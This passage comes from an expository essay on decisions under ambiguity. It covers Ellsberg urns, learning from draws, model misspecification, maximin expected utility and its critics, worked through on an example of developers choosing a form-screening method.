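for every p. The batch has 67.5 correct forms on average, against 60 for G, and the chance of fewer than 50 is below 1 in 10,000, against 1.7%. Two methods that each look like a gamble on p therefore make a combination that is both better and safer than the generalist.

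Defenders of the original argument can say that many bundles do not allow this hedge. A used car is sold whole, and the buyer cannot take the other side of half its repair bills. Developers who have only G and S can reduce but not remove their exposure to p by using both. The hedge also requires that wins can offset losses. If each form decides one applicant's case, splitting the batch does not help the applicant whose form went to the wrong method. Still, the aversion to the unknown urn in the two-draw calculation depends on forbidding the player a move that costs nothing. Halevy and Feltkamp accept that a player under such limits is not fully rational, even when the draws are repeated.

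### Learning from the draws

Suppose next that the player sees the first ball before she chooses a colour for the second. With a uniform prior, the second ball from the unknown urn has the same colour as the first with probability 2/3, so she should bet on that colour. She expects ½ + 2/3 = 7/6 wins from the unknown urn and 1 from the known urn. The unknown urn also lowers her chance of winning nothing from 1/4 to 1/6 and raises her chance of winning twice from 1/4 to 1/3. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore choose the unknown urn, however risk-averse she is.

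For any symmetric prior, the second guess is right with probability ½ + 2V. Thus V, which made the unknown urn unattractive to a player who had to commit herself, makes it valuable to a player who can learn. The advantage grows with more draws. A player who always backs the colour she has seen more often expects 73.8 wins in a hundred draws, against 50 from the known urn. *Even Risk-Averters may Love Risk* (Müller and Scarsini, 2002) analyses the choices of a risk-averse person who can learn in this way.

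Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Shunning uncertainty*, tested whether people see the advantage of learning from a first bet on an unknown bag. Each subject, blindfolded, filled a bag with ten chips from a box of 50 red and 50 black, and then chose whether to bet twice on that bag or twice on one with five chips of each colour. Random filling makes extreme mixes unlikely, so someone who learns correctly from the first draw wins the second bet only 54.5% of the time. In a version with four chips, they win it about 62% of the time. Only 23 of 68 subjects chose the unknown bag in these two versions, and nine of the 23 then bet against the colour that the first draw favoured. In another experiment, the unknown bag held two marbles of the same colour, so one draw revealed the colour of both, and 24 of 32 subjects chose it. Immediately afterwards, only ten of the 32 chose the unknown four-chip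 bag.

These results count against the idea that people carry over a sensible rule from ordinary life. Trautmann and Zeckhauser argue that people who repeatedly use the same dry cleaner or restaurant can usually learn from the first visit, so a rule adapted to such cases would often favour the unknown option.

Feedback can reverse the developers' choice of method. Suppose one of them thinks that p is 0.2 with probability 6/7 and 0.9 with probability 1/7. S would then get 56.5 forms right on average and G would get 60, so without feedback she would use G. But if somebody marks each answer at once, she can try S on the first ten forms, keep it if at least eight are right, and otherwise switch to G. This plan gets 62.7 forms right on average. Starting with G would not help her learn about p, because G is right 60% of the time whatever p is.

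The advantage depends on timely feedback and the freedom to change course. Halevy and Feltkamp exclude both, which fits a buyer who learns a car's condition only after she owns it, or a screening service that receives its scores only after it has sent out the whole batch.

### Two symmetric priors

So far the prior for the urn has mostly been uniform over the possible mixes. That is one way of treating red and black alike. Another is to imagine that someone tossed a fair coin for each of the 100 balls to decide its colour. Both give a single red draw a probability of ½, and a player with no information about the urn could defend either by saying that she has no reason to favour one colour. They disagree about almost everything else:

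| | Every mix equally likely | A coin toss for each ball |
|---|---|---|
| V | 1/12 | 1/400 |
| Standard deviation of wins, 100 bets on one colour | 29 | 7 |
| Chance of fewer than 30 wins | 30% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the second ball matches the first | 66.7% | 50.5% |

With the second prior, the unknown urn is only slightly riskier than the known one, whose standard deviation is 5, and the player can learn little from it. So whether ambiguity matters depends on the choice of prior, which the player's information does not settle.

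The same is true of the forms. The chance that S gets fewer than 50 right is 3.4% under the uniform prior from 0.2 to 0.9, but about 33% under the prior that gives 0.2 a probability of 6/7. Both priors are consistent with everything the developers know.

Data usually reduce this dependence, but they do not make every posterior probability trustworthy. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) discusses the false confidence theorem, which implies that if the prior is wrong, some false hypotheses will frequently receive high posterior probability. Some of these errors are harmless. For example, if p is exactly 0.5, a player with a uniform prior will still be more than 98% sure after 100 draws that p lies outside the range from 0.499 to 0.501, but no sensible bet depends on that. The theorem becomes a practical problem when the choice between two policies depends on the false hypothesis. A developer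 who must choose before any forms arrive has no data to correct her prior.

### When the model leaves out the truth

Misspecification is a more serious problem. It means that the agent's model excludes the true distribution, or that the prior gives it far too little weight. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, uses the term for the first case and notes that the influence of a poor prior generally fades as data accumulate, while more data generally do not fix a model that excludes the truth.

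This happens because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. A hypothesis with zero prior probability therefore stays at zero. Among the others, the odds in favor of the one that assigns the data the highest average log-probability grow exponentially. If the true distribution is among them, its posterior probability approaches one, because no other distribution has a higher log-probability on average. Otherwise, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the true distribution, where distance is the average shortfall in log-probability, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

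Suppose a developer's model allows only p = 0.2 and p = 0.9, while the true value is 0.5. She learns the type of each form afterwards. Each form of type X multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each form of type Y divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. After 50 of each, the odds have moved by a factor of about three trillion towards p = 0.2. The developer is now practically certain that S is right on 51% of forms, so she uses G, although S is actually right on 67.5%. The same thing happens for any true value between 0.364 and 0.58, and another thousand forms would make her more certain.

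A misspecified model can also converge on the right value but misstate the uncertainty. If forms arrive in packets of ten of the same type, but the model treats every form as independent, a thousand forms contain only as much information about p as a hundred. The model's margin of error for p will be too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Jewson describes a common remedy, raising the likelihood to a power below 1 so that each observation counts for less. A power of 0.1 would correct for the packets. It would not help the developer whose model omits 0.5, who would still become equally sure of 0.2 but take ten times as long.

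The damage can be worse when the agent's own actions determine what data it sees. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent repeatedly draws one model at random from its posterior and acts as if that model were true. One of their illustrations is a firm that is learning about demand while it sets prices. Here is a version with invented profits, where the noise around each average is the same:

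| Average profit per period | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| According to model H | 4 | 2 |
| According to model L | 1 | 3 |
| In fact, in market 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| In fact, in market 2 | 2 | 2.3 |

The high price is best under model H and the low price is best under model L, but both models are wrong. In market 1, a high price earns 3, which is closer to H's forecast, and a low price earns 3.5, which is closer to L's. Following either model increases support for it, so the firm eventually settles on one of them by chance. If it settles on H, it loses 0.5 in every period from then on. In market 2, a high price earns 2, which is closer to L's forecast, and a low price earns 2.3, which is closer to H's. Following either model now reduces support for it, so the firm keeps switching prices however much data it collects. Dai and colleagues prove that both patterns can make the total loss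 grow in proportion to time. A Thompson sampler avoids this if its posterior concentrates on a model that correctly identifies the best action.

### Other agents in the environment

Misspecification is especially likely when the environment contains other agents that learn. A complete hypothesis about such an agent must describe what it believes about the system and how it will respond to anything the system does. If the agent is about as complicated as the system, the system can usually represent only a simplified version of it.

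In the forms example, assuming a fixed p can lead to the wrong choice if p depends on whether the system uses S or G. Suppose that p is 0.8 while the system uses G, but falls to 0.25 when it uses S because people notice and submit more forms of type Y. The success rate of S is then only 53.75%, so G is always the better choice. The developer's model assumes a single fixed p, which she estimates from all the forms so far, and she uses S whenever her estimate is above 0.364. Using S lowers the estimate and using G raises it, so it hovers around 0.364. As a result, she uses S on about 79% of forms and gets about five fewer correct answers per hundred than if she always used G. She can't detect the problem from her running average, because it matches the overall share of type X in the data.

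*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) studies games in which players see only part of what their opponents do and treat their own models as approximations. Formenti distinguishes this from ambiguity, in which a player assumes that one of her models is right but does not know which. The difference affects which outcomes count as stable. A Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', need not be stable in Formenti's sense if it involves randomised strategies and the players worry that all their models may be wrong.

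### Broader priors, layered models and sensitivity checks

A Bayesian can answer that these examples show bad modelling and that a better model would fix them. That is true of these examples. A developer who allows every p from 0 to 1 will find 0.5. One who allows p to depend on the method in use will find 0.8 and 0.25, and will go back to G. She doesn't need to be sure that people respond to the system. She can use a hierarchical model, which assigns probabilities to several kinds of model and updates them with the data, and can start by giving 10% to the kind in which people respond.

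The reply works for failures that somebody has thought of. Jewson agrees that flexible models would remove many of the difficulties, but adds that they can require heavy computation and be hard to interpret, and that even very complex models may be misspecified. Another approach is to put a prior on the size of the model's error without saying what the error is. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) finds that this approach gives fragile results. Even if the assumed error becomes negligible, the posterior settles on one answer only if the prior gives large errors very little probability. The modeller has to choose how little, which is hard to do from data when the model fits badly.

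Sensitivity analysis is less demanding. The developer repeats the calculation with other priors or models and sees whether the decision changes. Jewson distinguishes informal checks, in which the developer tries whatever alternatives come to mind, from formal ones, which cover a whole class of models around the original or measure the effect of very small changes to it. Formal checks are rare in practice. If the developer of the screening system gets no feedback and wants as many correct answers as possible, even an informal check shows that the choice between S and G depends on her prior. She still has to choose a method, though, and has no further information to help her choose between the priors.

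## How to evaluate a policy by its worst prior in a set

A developer who has no grounds for choosing between priors can keep them all. She works out the expected utility of each method under every prior and judges the method by the lowest figure she gets. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, offered this as an explanation of Ellsberg's choices. The player knows too little about the unknown urn to form one prior, so she considers a set of them, and because she dislikes uncertainty she values each bet at its minimum:

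value(option) = lowest EU(option) under any prior in the set C

She then chooses the option with the highest value. This rule is called maximin expected utility, or "the maximin rule" for short. Others had proposed similar rules before. Gilboa and Schmeidler's new contribution, published in its final form in 1989, was a list of conditions on a person's preferences that hold exactly when she ranks options this way.

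### Options that pay lotteries

The conditions apply to options slightly richer than Savage's. In a framework Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, an option assigns each possible state a lottery with known odds instead of a definite prize. For a single draw from the unknown urn, the states are the ball's two possible colours.

| Option | If the ball is red | If the ball is black |
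|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 |
| Half-and-half mixture of the two bets | 50% chance of $100 | 50% chance of $100 |
| Bet on the known urn | 50% chance of $100 | 50% chance of $100 |

To mix the bets on red and black, someone tosses a fair coin after the draw to decide which bet counts. The mixture wins with probability one half whichever color is drawn, so it is equivalent to a bet on the known urn. An option that gives the same lottery in every state is constant, and uncertainty about the state cannot affect it.

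### The axioms

Four of the six axioms are also axioms of Anscombe and Aumann's expected-utility theory. First, the player can rank any two options, and her rankings are transitive. Second, if one option's lottery is at least as good as another's whichever ball comes out, she likes that option at least as much, so adding a $10 consolation prize for black cannot make a bet on red worse. Third, no preference is infinitely strong. If she prefers known red to unknown red, and unknown red to nothing, she still prefers known red to unknown red when the bet on known red has a small enough chance of being void. Fourth, she prefers at least one option to another.

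Expected utility needs one more axiom, independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes the player's preference between them. Ellsberg's player, who is indifferent between red and black from the unknown urn, violates this. If each bet is mixed half and half with a bet on black, the bet on red becomes a 50% chance of $100 whatever the ball's color, while the bet on black is unchanged. Under independence she should still be indifferent, but she prefers the 50% chance. As Gilboa and Marinacci explain, an uncertain option can be hedged by mixing it with a different one but not with itself, and the independence axiom does not account for this.

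Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with a constant option, a condition they call certainty independence. Suppose the player prefers known red to unknown red, then learns that a coin toss may replace whichever bet she chooses with a sure $40. The $40 does not depend on the ball, so it cannot hedge either bet, and she has no reason to change her preference. Gilboa and Marinacci compare such a mixture to a change in the unit of measurement.

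The remaining axiom is uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. Halevy and Feltkamp derived this preference for mixtures from risk aversion over several draws, but here it is an assumption and applies to a single draw. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, point out that the odds of the mixing device must be known. A coin of unknown bias would bring back the ambiguity that the mixture is supposed to remove.

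### Why the axioms lead to a minimum

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if, for some utility function and some closed, convex set C of priors, she ranks options by their lowest expected utility over C. Closed means that C includes its boundary, and convex means that it contains every weighted average of its members. Such a set is also called a credal set. Her preferences determine C uniquely and the utility function up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

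Requiring the set to be convex does not change the decision maker's choices. Expected utility under an average of two priors lies between the expected utilities under each, so adding averages to a set never lowers the minimum. For the same reason, if the set is a range of values for p and an option's expected utility is linear in p, only the two ends of the range need checking.

We can illustrate the main steps of the proof with the unknown urn, where an option has utility x if the ball is red and y if it is black.

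1. Among constant options, certainty independence is the ordinary independence axiom for known odds, so the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern supplies a utility function. Every other option is exactly as good as some constant one. Let V(x, y) be the utility of that constant option.
2. Certainty independence implies that multiplying x and y by a positive number multiplies V by the same number, and that adding a constant to both adds the same constant to V.
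3. With uncertainty aversion as well, the value of a half-and-half mixture is at least the average of the two values. The options that are at least as good as a given one therefore form a convex region.
4. At any point on the edge of a convex region, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The line corresponds to a weighted sum of x and y. The weights cannot be negative, because a better prize never makes an option worse, and they add up to one, because of the rule about adding constants. They are therefore the probabilities of red and black under some prior.
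5. Expected utility under that prior equals V at the point where the line touches and is never below V anywhere else. V is therefore the smallest of the expected utilities under all the priors found in this way.

With more than two states, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents take the place of lines.

Suppose the probability of red in C runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and an option pays x on red and y on black. Its value is 0.4x + 0.6y if it pays more on red, and 0.6x + 0.4y if it pays more on black. On a graph of x against y, the lines joining equally good options bend where x = y, where the payoff is the same for either color. Under a single prior, the lines would be straight. Gilboa and Marinacci add that C contains only one prior exactly when a half-and-half mixture of two equally good options is never better than either.

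### Ellsberg's problems again

Let winning $100 have utility 1 and winning nothing have utility 0, so that a bet's value under the maximin rule is its lowest probability of winning. If the probability of red in the unknown urn has the same range from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on red is worth 0.4 because the worst case is a 0.4 probability of red, and a bet on black is also worth 0.4 because the worst case is a 0.6 probability of red. A bet on either colour from the known urn is worth 0.5. The maximin rule can therefore prefer the known urn for both colours, because it uses a different prior to evaluate each bet on the unknown urn.

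This explanation needs neither a second draw nor risk aversion. It can also account for a large premium, since the player would choose the known urn even if it had only 41 red balls. Any range that starts below 0.49 explains why some of Ellsberg's subjects accepted a known urn with 49 red balls.

In the urn with three colours, every prior gives red a probability of 1/3. If the player's set of priors allows every possible number of black balls, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The table compares this set with a much narrower one.

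| Bet | Any number of black balls from 0 to 60 | From 25 to 35 black balls |
|---|---|---|
| A: red | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| B: black | 0 | 0.278 |
| C: red or yellow | 0.333 | 0.611 |
| D: black or yellow | 0.667 | 0.667 |

With both sets she prefers A to B and D to C, as Ellsberg's subjects did, because she values the bet on black as if black were as rare as possible and the bet on red or yellow as if black were as common as possible. As is also usual, she is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, and she prefers a half-and-half mixture of those two bets to either one, because the mixture wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

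With the wider set, as Machina and Siniscalchi point out, the player is oddly indifferent between A and C, although C also pays on yellow. With the narrower set she clearly prefers C. Extreme pessimism fits less well with common sense, and it isn't needed to explain Ellsberg's results. The range for black only has to include numbers of balls both below and above 30. If it ran from 32 to 40, she would prefer black to red, and her choices would be compatible with a single prior.

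Ellsberg suggested a rule of this kind. The player forms a best estimate of the probabilities and also keeps a set of distributions that she cannot confidently rule out. She values each bet at a weighted average of its expected utility under the estimate and its lowest expected utility over the set. The more confident she is in the estimate, the more weight she gives it. Suppose she estimates 30 black balls, cannot rule out any number from 0 to 60, and gives her estimate a weight of 5/6. Mixing the estimate with the set then gives a range from 25 to 35, so her values are the same as those in the right-hand column.

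### What the set means, and how to choose one

The theorem derives the set C from preferences, so it is risky to treat C as a record of what somebody believes. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) describes the members of C as decision weights and argues that the set may overstate or understate how ambiguous a person's beliefs are. For example, a player might think that any number of black balls is possible, but value each bet by giving two-thirds of the weight to its worst case and one-third to its best. She would value black at 2/9 and red or yellow at 5/9. A maximin player who thinks that black and yellow each have a probability of at least 2/9 would assign the same values and make the same choices in Ellsberg's problem, so an observer could not tell whose beliefs were vaguer.

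The developers of the screening system, by contrast, have no settled preferences from which to infer a set of priors, so they must choose one before they can apply the rule. Introspection is a poor guide because, as Nehring notes, even the decision maker usually finds it hard to say where her range of reasonable beliefs ends.

Sometimes known facts limit the set of priors, as when the urn has between 0 and 60 black balls or the developers know that p lies between 0.2 and 0.9. Facts can also restrict how probabilities relate to each other. Gilboa and Marinacci give an example with three states in which a person knows only that, if state 1 does not occur, state 2 has a probability of at least 2/3. The set then contains every prior that makes state 2 at least twice as probable as state 3. Listing only the lowest possible probability of each event would lose some of this information, because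 the list would also permit probabilities of 2/3, 0 and 1/3 for states 1, 2 and 3, which make state 3 more probable than state 2.

A sample can narrow the set further. Suppose the developers check 100 forms from the population the system will serve and find that 50 are of type X. The usual 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, and the method for calculating it captures the true value in about 95% of samples. S gets at least 62 forms in a hundred right on average throughout this interval, so it is better than G. A 99.9% interval starts at about 0.34, where S gets fewer than 60 right, so the maximin rule would select G. The choice between S and G therefore depends on the confidence level. The interval is also of little use if the forms that arrive later come from a different population.

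When the developers fear a change of that kind, they can put a ball around the training distribution, meaning a set that contains every distribution within some distance of it. Hansen and Sargent construct sets of priors like this around a baseline, using a measure of divergence and an upper limit κ. One of their measures is relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If half the training forms are of type X, the divergence of a distribution with share p is

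p × log(2p) + (1 − p) × log(2(1 − p))

with natural logarithms. Setting κ = 0.02 gives a range for p from about 0.40 to 0.60, which favours S. Setting κ = 0.05 gives about 0.34 to 0.66, which favours G.

The number κ has no obvious meaning in itself, but Hansen and Sargent suggest using the link between these divergences and statistical tests to help choose it. If the true share is at the edge of the smaller ball, a hundred forms will typically multiply the odds of that share against the training share by about 7, which is modest evidence. For the larger ball, the factor is about 150. The smaller ball therefore suits someone who wants to guard only against shifts that would be hard to detect in a hundred forms.

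The measure of distance matters as well as the radius. A ball defined by relative entropy, however large, excludes any new type of form, because relative entropy is infinite whenever a distribution gives some probability to a case that never occurs under the baseline. Gilboa and Marinacci mention balls that use an ordinary distance between probabilities. If such a ball contains every distribution that differs from the baseline by at most 0.05 in the probability of any event, up to 5% of the forms can be of a type that the training data lack.

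Developers can also build the set from a list of subgroups. Suppose the forms come from three offices with type X shares of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.8, and nobody knows how many forms each office will send. The set contains all mixtures of the three, so the worst case for each method is a single office. S does worst at the first office, where it gets 64.75 right, and the rule selects S. If a fourth office has a share of 0.25, the minimum for S falls to 53.75 and the rule selects G, even if that office has never sent more than a handful of forms. A developer who knows that the fourth office will send at most a tenth of the forms can add this as a constraint, which raises the lowest possible share to 0.43 and makes S the better choice again.

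All of these methods depend on the developer's judgement. A developer who rejects a single prior as arbitrary still has to choose a confidence level, a radius or a list of groups, and in each of these examples that choice determines whether the system uses S or G.

### The maximin verdict on the forms

Using only the known range from 0.2 to 0.9, the worst cases for the three methods are:

| Method | Lowest average number right in 100 | Share of type X at which this happens |
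|---|---|---|
| G | 60 | any |
| S | 51 | 0.2 |
| T | 45.5 | 0.9 |

The rule selects G. It would also select G for a single form, because it evaluates S at a low p and T at a high one. This single-form choice is the counterpart of Ellsberg's choice.

Only the lower end of the range affects the comparison of S with G. Raising the upper end from 0.9 to 1 would improve S's best case without changing its value under this rule. One of the main disputes about the rule is whether it should ignore so much possible gain.

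The client's cut-off does not affect the choice here, though it could reverse it under a uniform prior. If p is 0.2, for example, S has about a 76% chance of getting fewer than 55 forms right, compared with 13% for G. Since S is less accurate than G on every form when p is 0.2, S's worst case is worse than G's for any client who never prefers fewer correct forms to more.

The comparison also comes out the same whether the forms share one p or each has its own. Under a single prior, giving each form its own p made S much safer, because high and low values cancelled out. To combine sets of priors for separate uncertainties, Gilboa and Schmeidler pair every prior in one set with every prior in the other, treat the uncertainties as independent, and then include all averages of the resulting priors. One of these combinations gives every form a p of 0.2, so S still gets 51 right in the worst case.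 A developer who follows the maximin rule therefore gains nothing by diversifying across many independent sources if each source could be as bad as the others.

She can still benefit from hedging. Giving half of the batch to S and half to T produces 67.5 correct forms on average for any shared p. If each form may have its own p, however, a division fixed in advance no longer guarantees that average. The forms that go to S might all have a p of 0.2 and those that go to T a p of 0.9, which would lower the average to 48.25. Tossing a fair coin separately for each form restores the guarantee, because a random choice between S and T is right with probability 67.5% whatever the form's p is.

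This assumes that she judges the randomised policy as a whole, before the coin toss. If she considered the worst p only after the toss, she would have a specialist with a worst-case success rate of 51% or 45.5%, and would wish she had chosen G. The axioms assume the first, more favourable view, since they define a mixture by the lottery it gives in each state.

### Wald and the least favourable prior

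The maximin rule comes from statistics. In the 1940s Abraham Wald studied how a statistician should choose a procedure for drawing conclusions from data governed by an unknown parameter. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) describes each procedure by its expected loss for every possible value of the parameter. A Bayesian averages these losses over a prior. In a 1950 book, Wald proposed that a statistician who has no prior, or does not know it, could reasonably minimise the largest expected loss instead. If we replace loss with utility, this is the maximin rule applied to a set that contains every possible distribution.

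Leonid Hurwicz extended the idea to smaller sets of priors in 1951. Gilboa and Schmeidler remark that their axioms also support Wald's criterion, if we interpret C as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. They distinguish Wald's criterion from Savage's minimax regret, which compares each option with the best one available.

A game illustrates the close connection between Wald's approach and Bayesian choice. The developer picks a policy, and an adversary picks a prior from C to minimise her expected utility. If she moves first, the highest expected utility she can guarantee is her maximin value. If the adversary moves first, she can choose the best policy for his prior. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for games in 1928, she can guarantee the same expected utility in either order when C is closed and convex, there are finitely many methods and states,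 and she may randomise. The prior that the adversary would pick if he moved first is the least favourable prior.

A maximin policy is therefore also optimal for a Bayesian who holds the least favourable prior. The two games have a common value, v. Under the least favourable prior, no policy has an expected utility above v. The maximin policy has an expected utility of at least v under every prior in C, including the least favourable one, so its expected utility under that prior is exactly v.

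If the developer can use G, S, T and a coin, the maximin policy is to toss the coin to choose between S and T, and v is 67.5 correct forms in a hundred. A prior under which p averages 0.5 is least favourable. Under such a prior, S, T and any mixture of them get 67.5 right, and G gets 60. Without the coin, the maximin choice is G, which is not the best policy under any prior. So in this example, maximin leads the developer to a choice that no Bayesian would make only if she cannot or will not randomise.

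Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that a person who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if she were maximising expected utility under one prior, even if she uses the minimax rule and her preferences do not fit any single prior. This weakens the claim that a maximin agent must make choices that Bayesians cannot explain. If we see only one choice from a menu that includes randomised policies, we can't tell which rule produced it.

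The two rules still differ in where the prior comes from. A Bayesian settles her beliefs about p before she looks at the available methods, whereas the least favourable prior depends on those methods. If only G and S are available, the prior that supports the maximin choice must have an average p of at most 0.364; if only G and T are available, the average must be at least 0.636. If T's accuracy on type Y fell from 95% to 85%, the average for the choice between S and T would move from 0.5 to 0.45, although nobody had learned anything about the forms.

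Knowing the least favourable prior is not always enough to identify the maximin policy. A Bayesian who thinks p averages 0.5 is indifferent between using S for every form, using T for every form, and tossing a coin, but only tossing a coin guarantees an average of 67.5 correct forms whatever p is.

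## Where the worst-prior rule fails, and the rules proposed to replace it

The maximin rule gives the developer the best guarantee that holds for every distribution in her set. Critics object that the rule's choice depends too much on where she draws the boundary of the set, and that the guarantee can require giving up more than it is worth. Some add that an agent who can toss a coin does not need the rule.

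### The lowest admissible share settles the choice

In the forms example, the maximin choice between G and S depends only on whether the lowest admissible p is above or below 0.364. Suppose the developers' range runs from 0.36 to 0.9. In the worst case, S then gets 59.8 forms per hundred right, 0.2 fewer than G, so the rule selects G. At higher values of p, however, G may get up to 29.5 fewer forms per hundred right than S.

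The developers may have good evidence that p is near 0.8 and have included 0.36 only to be careful, but the rule does not use this information. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) point out in *Robust Robustness* that a set of priors cannot express more confidence in some members than in others, so a prior added out of caution counts as much as the rest.

A larger set of priors does not always lead to a more cautious choice either. Economists usually call a maximin agent more ambiguity-averse when her set grows, but *Playing it Safe* (2023) observes that the new priors may be especially bad for the safe option. Suppose the developers realise that up to 30% of the forms could be of a new type Z, on which G is right 20% of the time and S 50%. The worst case for G falls from 60% to 48%, while the worst case for S falls only from 51% to 50.7%. The rule now selects S, although S's accuracy still depends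 on p and G's does not.

A defender can say that although the choice switches abruptly at 0.364, the two methods have almost the same worst case near that point, so a small error in the limit barely changes the guarantee. The Bayesian's choice also switches when her average for p crosses 0.364, but her average depends on how likely the low values are. If she gives p = 0.2 a probability of 1% and p = 0.8 the rest, her average is 0.794 and she uses S. A maximin agent who considers p = 0.2 possible at all must treat S as if it would get 51 right. This is easy to defend when the limit is a fact, such as the number of balls in an urn, but hard when the developer has picked it.

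### Guarantees that fail just outside the set

Ball and Kattwinkel examine what happens when the set is slightly wrong. A seller has one item and knows only that the median of what a buyer might pay is $100. If she asks $100, the buyer accepts at least half the time, so she earns at least $50 on average, and no other price guarantees as much. But suppose the median is really $99.99. Then half of all buyers might pay nothing and the other half exactly $99.99, so she would never sell at $100.

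The trouble arises because the seller tailors her price to the adversary's worst distribution, which puts half the buyers at exactly $100, so she charges $100. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that this is common. In a broad class of problems involving payments, if the adversary's distribution has only finitely many possible values, the resulting guarantee is either trivial or fails at distributions arbitrarily close to the set. If the seller instead knows the mean valuation and a limit on the average squared valuation, her best policy is to draw a price at random from an interval, and small errors in her information do little damage.

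They repair this by adding every prior within some chosen distance of the original set and solving the problem again. The guarantee then changes gradually with the distance. In the simplest version, the seller asks $99, which earns at least $49.50 for any median of $99 or more. She gives up 50 cents of her guarantee for protection against a one-dollar error, though she has to decide how large an error to allow for.

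A Bayesian can make the same mistake. If she is certain that every buyer would pay exactly $100, she also charges $100. The maximin seller is more prone to it because she searches for the worst case, which often consists of a few exact values. In the forms example, a small error does little harm. If p is 0.19 when the developers thought it was at least 0.2, S gets 50.45 right on average instead of 51. The developers would have to worry if the system handled forms differently on either side of a sharp cut-off.

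### Scenarios in which almost nothing helps

A set of priors may include disasters. In one example from discussions of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that reason with sets of distributions, a gambler choosing between slot machines cannot rule out that a meteor will come through the ceiling. If the meteor kills her whichever machine she plays, every option has the same worst case. The rule leaves her indifferent, and she can break the tie by looking at the scenarios without a meteor. But if saying goodbye to her family would make the meteor slightly less bad, the rule requires her to leave the machines and say goodbye, however improbable the meteor is.

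The same could happen with the forms. Suppose the developers cannot rule out that every scan is corrupted, in which case G and S get nothing right. A third method enters a default answer, which is right on 2% of corrupted forms and 10% of normal ones. Its worst case is 2% correct, compared with zero for G and S, so the rule selects it.

Infra-Bayesians avoid this by combining ordinary probabilities with worst cases. The gambler might give 95% to the hypothesis that the machines work normally and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen. She uses the worst case only within the second hypothesis. If nothing helps there, that hypothesis lowers the value of every option by the same amount and doesn't affect her choice. If goodbyes help a little, she gives that benefit a weight of 5%, which might justify a phone call but not giving up the machines. With the same weights, G averages 0.95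 × 60 = 57 correct forms and the default method averages 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6.

This requires a probability for the disaster, which is the kind of number the agent said she lacked, but an upper limit would be enough. If the developers know that corruption has a probability of at most 5%, the worst case for G is again 57 and the worst case for the default method is 9.6. The rule fails only if the developers are unwilling to say that the disaster is unlikely.

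### Refusing almost every bet

In 2014 Nate Soares published a series of posts about the maximin rule on the forum LessWrong, under the username So8res. In one of his examples, a coin has landed, and the agent knows only that its probability of heads was between 0.4 and 0.6. She is offered two tickets at 50 cents each, one that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and one that pays $1.10 if it landed tails. Each ticket has an expected loss of 6 cents in its worst case, so she refuses either ticket on its own, although she would buy both together for a certain profit of 10 cents. A Bayesian always wants at least one of the tickets, because she must assign a probability of at least one half to one of the two sides.

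The agent refuses more bets as her range of probabilities widens. A companion post, *Knightian uncertainty*, describes a tennis match in which one player would win 99 times out of 100, but the agent does not know which one. A bookmaker offers her odds of two to one on either player. The worst case for each bet is an expected loss of 97 cents per dollar staked, so she declines. The last post, also called *Knightian uncertainty*, makes the range as wide as possible. If the match is over and the agent allows a probability of 0 or 1 for each player, she turns down odds of a billion to one.

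The economists James Dow and Sérgio da Costa Werlang showed in 1992 that an ambiguity-averse investor may neither buy nor sell an asset across a wide range of prices. If a ticket pays $1 for a red ball and the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, a maximin investor buys below 40 cents, sells above 60, and does nothing in between. A risk-neutral Bayesian is indifferent at only one price and trades at any other.

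Refusing a bet can be sensible when the person offering it may know more, and Soares accepts that people are right to be suspicious of bookmakers. He adds that a Bayesian can be suspicious too, by lowering her probability of winning when somebody offers her a bet. His main point is that most decisions do not allow a refusal, because inaction is also an option with consequences. The developers have to send the forms somewhere, so refusing the bet on p means using G, which gets four in ten wrong.

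Soares also denies that the rule is cautious. He imagines two boxes with two drawers each, and an agent who does not know which box she faces. Drawer B pays $2 in one box and $10 in the other. Drawer A loses $1,000 in 99% of cases, but in the worse box it has a higher expected value than drawer B. The maximin agent assumes the worse box and opens drawer A. This example is a fair warning to anyone who expects the rule to prevent disasters, but it hardly shows a defect in how the rule treats ambiguity, because the odds inside the drawers are known. An agent who minds losing $1,000 more than the dollar amount suggests should give that loss a lower utility, whichever rule she uses.

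### A coin toss that removes the ambiguity

The agent at the tennis match can accept the bookmaker's offer if she tosses a fair coin to choose a player. She then wins half the time whoever is better, and at two to one she gains 50 cents on average for each dollar staked. Howard Raiffa raised this objection to Ellsberg in 1961. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) illustrates it with two urns. One has 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other has 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. The player may bet on white, green or yellow. If she lets a fair coin decide between green and yellow, she wins 50% of the time, compared with 49% for white, so a player who can do this has no reason to bet on white.

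As with the coin that chose between S and T, the benefit depends on whether she looks for the worst case before or after the toss. If the probability of green is between 0.4 and 0.6, the plan is worth 0.5 before the toss, but the bet she holds afterwards is worth only 0.4.

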